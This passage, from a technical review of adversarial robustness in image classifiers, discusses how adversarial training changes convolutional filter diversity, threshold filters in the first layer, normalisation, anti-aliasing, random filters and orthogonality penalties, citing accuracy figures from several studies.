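| Adversarially trained | 39 | 21 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

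The nine directions were nearly the same in both groups. Adversarial training therefore spreads the filters more evenly over the existing kinds of pattern rather than producing new ones. The pool mostly reflects CIFAR networks, which have about 9 million filters each, compared with 2 million for the ImageNet networks.

Compared layer by layer, the robust networks also had fewer sparse filters and more orthogonal filterbanks. On CIFAR, the differences were largest in the first layer and the last fifth of the network. The deepest filters of a standard WideResNet-34-10 mostly looked like blurs, while those of an adversarially trained one had more structure.

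The differences between filters in robust and standard networks shrink as the dataset becomes harder. Gavrikov and Keuper described each filter by its position along nine common directions. They then compared the distributions of these positions in the two kinds of network using a symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.55 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 on ImageNet. By contrast, the average loss of clean accuracy in the same networks is largest on ImageNet, so changes in filter patterns are unlikely to explain much of that loss.

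Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the variety reflects how much of a network's capacity the task takes up. A network with 9 million filters has far more than it needs to separate ten classes, and standard training leaves many of them redundant. Adversarial training is a harder task and uses more of them. More classes or more varied images have the same effect without any attacks. The earlier collection supports this account. When Gavrikov and Keuper trained oversized networks on CIFAR-10 in the standard way, the entropy of the deepest layers fell close to zero and many filters became sparse. The same networks degenerated less on CIFAR-100.

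The small difference on ImageNet may have other causes. The ImageNet networks were smaller, their robust accuracy was low, and their attack budget was half as large as on CIFAR. Gavrikov and Keuper call their layer-by-layer results for ImageNet less conclusive, partly because they had few networks to compare.

Some of the difference on CIFAR may come from training settings. The robust networks came from many research teams, some of which used extra images, while the standard networks were all trained with the same settings. *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules* (Grabinski, 2025), a thesis that seems to use the same pairs of networks, describes these standard settings. They include weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero unless it is needed for the task and so directly affects sparsity. Training both versions of each network with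 the same images and settings would give a cleaner comparison.

### Threshold filters in the first layer

The first layer is an exception to the greater variety. In standard CIFAR networks, it contains the usual mix of filters, including detectors of edges and patches of colour. In almost all the robust networks, many first-layer filters instead compute a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values at a single pixel.

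Gavrikov and Keuper think these filters act as thresholds when combined with the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. Suppose a filter computes a pixel's brightness minus 0.7. A pixel with a brightness of 0.5 gives −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise the brightness to about 0.53, but the output is still 0. The protection is partial, because a pixel at 0.69 can cross the threshold and any change above 0.7 passes through.

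To check this idea, they compared one network's first feature maps for an ordinary image of a cat and an attacked version. The threshold filters had removed the attack's changes from parts of the image, such as the cat or the background. This visual check covers only one network and doesn't show how much of the robustness comes from these filters. But the mechanism is plausible and resembles the one Ford and colleagues suspected in a robust network for handwritten digits.

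Threshold filters could also contribute to the poor accuracy on low-contrast images. At 10% contrast, all pixel values lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7 outputs zero everywhere, while an edge detector still responds weakly. Filters with thresholds near 0.5 would still work, so the damage would depend on the values of a network's thresholds, which the survey did not examine. The largest contrast losses occurred on ImageNet, but the survey left out the first layer of the ImageNet networks because its filters are larger than 3 by 3.

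### Whether robustness requires diversity

The survey supports only the claim that diverse filters accompany robustness. It does not show that a network needs diverse filters to be robust, or that having them is enough to make it robust.

Diverse filters are not enough to make a network robust. Standard ImageNet networks have highly diverse filters, yet an attack at the usual budget reduces their accuracy to almost nothing. The random filters of an untrained network have nearly the maximum variance entropy, but its predictions are guesses. Variance entropy measures how widely the filter patterns spread, not whether they are useful. Gavrikov and Keuper also conclude that filter quality alone doesn't make a network robust.

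They do suggest that good filters should in theory be necessary, but a survey of existing networks can't establish this. If adversarial training makes networks use filters that would otherwise be inactive, all 71 networks would have diverse filters even if the diversity didn't improve robustness. A single robust network without diverse filters would refute the claim, and there is some evidence that such networks exist. The first layers of robust CIFAR networks contain many similar filters. Transformers process images mainly through attention, which combines information from distant parts of an image, rather than through stacks of 3-by-3 filters. One transformer, ViT-g/14, has among the highest robust accuracies on ImageNet. Diverse 3-by-3 filters could therefore be necessary only in convolutional networks, and perhaps only in some layers.

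### Retraining only some layers

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tested which layers a network needs for robustness. They divided ResNets and VGG networks, an older convolutional design, into six blocks. They trained the whole network in the standard way, then reset some blocks and retrained only those blocks, using adversarial training. They also did the reverse, starting with an adversarially trained network and retraining some blocks in the standard way.

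On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining the early blocks made the network robust to 200-step PGD, even though the later blocks kept their standard weights. Retraining only the late blocks did not make it robust. In the reverse experiment, retraining the first two blocks with standard training removed the robustness and barely changed clean accuracy. In a layer-by-layer test of a ResNet-18, the benefit levelled off after the first seven layers, and the first layer contributed the most.

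These results don't fit the idea that diverse filters make a network robust. The survey found the greatest gain in diversity in the deepest layers, but retraining only those layers adversarially did little for robustness. The first layer mattered most, and robust networks have many similar filters there. A CIFAR-10 network could also be robust with deep filters from standard training, which suggests that the diversity of deep filters in other robust networks is largely a by-product.

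The inference combines two studies, since Siddiqui and Breuel did not measure diversity. The failure of late retraining also doesn't mean that late filters never matter, because a late layer can't repair information that an attack has already distorted. The researchers found signs of such early distortion. In a standard network, attacked and unaltered images produced clearly different features after the first block, and the two sets had almost no overlap by the fourth. Adversarial training brought them close together. The finding also fits the high criticality of early layers in adversarially trained ResNet-50s.

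On ImageNet, the middle blocks of a ResNet-50 were important too. Siddiqui and Breuel think this is partly because the early blocks contain only a small share of the network's weights. Training on ImageNet used a single-step attack to save time, so these results are somewhat less certain than those on CIFAR-10.

### The same filters with different normalisation

A network's accuracy also depends on what happens between the filters. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map:

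new value = γ · (old value − mean) / (standard deviation) + β.

The mean and standard deviation come from the training images, and the network learns γ and β. Attacked images produce larger means and standard deviations than unaltered ones, so settings that suit one kind of image may not suit the other.

Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet using only attacked images. It scored 62.3% on unaltered images, compared with 78.9% for standard training. They then kept the filters fixed and retrained only the normalisation layers on unaltered images for a few passes. Accuracy on unaltered images rose to 73%, recovering nearly two thirds of the loss. The robust filters must still have extracted most of the information needed to classify ordinary images.

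The 73% is the accuracy on clean images only. Fitting the normalisation layers to clean images may well have made the network easier to attack, so the result doesn't remove the trade-off. But it is evidence against one simple explanation of the accuracy loss, that adversarial training produces filters too poor for ordinary images.

In the reverse experiment, Xie and Yuille took filters from standard training and retrained the normalisation layers on attacked images. The network scored 0% under 2,000 steps of PGD, so its diverse filters did not make it robust, even with normalisation layers adapted to attacks.

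In another version, they trained one set of filters on both kinds of image but gave each kind its own normalisation layers. With the layers for unaltered images, the network scored 79.3% on those images, slightly above standard training. With the layers for attacked images, it scored 64.4% on unaltered images and 38.3% under attack. Accuracy on unaltered images therefore differed by about 15 points even though the filters, and so their diversity, were the same. The design is hard to use in practice because the choice of layers depends on whether someone has altered the image, which is unknown.

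Group normalisation avoids this choice by calculating the mean and standard deviation within each image. Xie and Yuille used it in a network trained on a mix of unaltered and attacked images. The network reached 67.5% clean accuracy and 39.0% under attack, compared with 62.3% and 39.2% for the network with batch normalisation that saw only attacked images. Together, better normalisation and training on unaltered images raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points and lowered accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points, but clean accuracy was still 11.4 points lower than with standard training.

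### Downsampling without false patterns

Convolutional networks repeatedly shrink their feature maps, often by keeping every second value. This can create false patterns, called aliasing. For example, if the values in a row alternate between 1 and 0, keeping every second one leaves all ones, or all zeros if the row shifts by one pixel. An attacker could exploit this by adding fine patterns that turn into coarse ones inside the network.

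Grabinski found that adversarially trained networks downsample with less aliasing than standard ones, and developed two methods to prevent aliasing. Frequency Low Cut pooling calculates the Fourier transform of a feature map, removes the frequencies too high for the smaller map, and converts the result back. The second method also avoids the ripples that such a sharp cut can leave.

Both methods made networks more robust without adversarial training. They also made training with single-step attacks more stable and helped prevent catastrophic overfitting. Grabinski found that aliasing rises during catastrophic overfitting and used the rise as a signal to stop training. None of this requires more diverse filters. Removing high frequencies could in principle make a network depend more on low ones, which would be a disadvantage in fog. However, these methods remove only frequencies that the smaller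 map can't represent anyway.

### Filters that stay random

One way to keep filters diverse is to prevent them from learning. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze the 3-by-3 filters of a small ResNet at their random starting values and trained the rest of the network on CIFAR-10. After each frozen layer they added learned 1-by-1 filters, which form weighted sums of the feature maps. Convolution is linear, so a weighted sum of two maps is the same as the output of one combined filter:

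w₁ · (F₁ ∗ X) + w₂ · (F₂ ∗ X) = (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂) ∗ X,

where X is the input, F₁ and F₂ are random filters, and ∗ stands for convolution. The network can therefore build useful filters out of random ones.

The researchers varied the expansion factor E, the number of frozen filterbanks for each output map. With E = 128, the frozen network scored 91.9% on clean images, about the same as an ordinary network's 91.6%. A third version, with the same added layers but trainable 3-by-3 filters, scored 91.4%.

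Some of the robustness results suggest that diverse filters help. The third version had the least diverse filters, and it was less robust than the ordinary network. But at E = 16 and E = 32, the frozen network was slightly less robust than the ordinary network, even though its combined filters were more diverse. As E increased, the frozen network's combined filters became less diverse, yet it became more robust and eventually surpassed both other networks. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that diversity only partly explains robustness.

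The range of filters the frozen network can represent doesn't explain the later gains either. In this architecture, nine random filterbanks per output map are enough to build almost any set of filters, yet robustness kept improving up to the largest values of E. The later gains must come from how the added layers affect training. The attack was also very weak, a single gradient step with a budget of 1/255, and the researchers say the improvement falls well short of what adversarial training achieves.

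Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters*, replaced some of a network's learned filters with random ones and reported better robustness than earlier defences. Their result doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the method draws new random filters for every prediction (*Distributional Adversarial Loss*, 2024). An attacker can't know which filters the network will use, and this unpredictability may provide much of the protection. RobustBench excludes networks that make random predictions for a similar reason. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* instead uses several networks, each with one fixed set of random filters, and takes a majority vote. This removes the unpredictability but adds the benefit of combining several networks.

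### Penalties on overlapping filters

A more direct approach is to add a penalty to the training loss when filters overlap. Kurtz, Bar and Giryes (2023), in *Group Orthogonalization Regularization For Vision Models Adaptation and Robustness*, divided each layer's filterbanks into groups and used

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · the sum over groups of ‖WᵀW − I‖².

Each column of W is one filterbank, and WᵀW contains the overlaps between all pairs. The penalty is zero when every bank has length 1 and all the banks in a group are perpendicular. Two banks of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 between them add 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 to the penalty. Applying the penalty within groups saves computation and avoids requiring more perpendicular banks than the space has dimensions.

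They combined the penalty with TRADES and with friendly adversarial training (FAT), which uses weaker attacks during training. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images, then under AutoAttack, for WideResNets on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | No penalty | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, batch normalisation | 83.73 / 52.45 | 84.01 / 53.14 | 84.63 / 52.33 |
| TRADES, group normalisation | 81.88 / 49.72 | 82.72 / 50.66 | 83.86 / 51.56 |
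| FAT, batch normalisation | 88.60 / 43.62 | 88.85 / 43.71 | 88.83 / 43.39 |
| FAT, group normalisation | 82.83 / 34.19 | 88.17 / 45.04 | 87.87 / 44.52 |

Clean accuracy rose in all eight comparisons and robust accuracy in six. With batch normalisation, robust accuracy changed by less than a point, which could be chance. The gain of nearly 11 points in the last row is relative to an unusually weak network trained without the penalty. Adding the penalty brought accuracy only 1.4 points above that of the FAT network with batch normalisation and no penalty, so the penalty seems mainly to have repaired a training run that was going badly.

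Kurtz and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the features became more diverse. But orthogonal filterbanks don't have to contain diverse filters. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs could have the filterbanks (p, p) and (p, −p), where p is a single pattern such as a blur. These filterbanks are orthogonal because their overlaps cancel, yet every filter is p or its negative, so the variance entropy is zero.

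Orthogonality may also help for a reason unrelated to diversity. A layer with orthogonal weights doesn't enlarge a small change in its input, so an attack has less effect on the final scores. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that adjusting the strength of an orthogonality penalty can improve both accuracy and robustness.

Two other methods sound similar but act on features or gradients. *Orthogonal Projection Loss* (2021) applies its penalty to the features a network computes, not to its filters. Adding it to three forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.1, 0.8 and 2.2 points. *DRIFT* (2025) trains several filters to have different gradients, so that an attack designed for one is unlikely to work on another. In its transfer tests, which used 40 steps of PGD at 4/255, attacks on one filter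 rarely worked on the others. Those tests don't cover an attacker who targets all the filters at once.

Gavrikov and Keuper ended their survey by asking whether penalizing poor filter quality during training would make networks more robust. No study from 2023 to 2026 appears to have tested this with variance entropy itself. The closest is the orthogonality penalty of Kurtz and colleagues. A direct test should probably exclude the first layer, because forcing diversity there could remove the threshold filters that adversarial training tends to produce.
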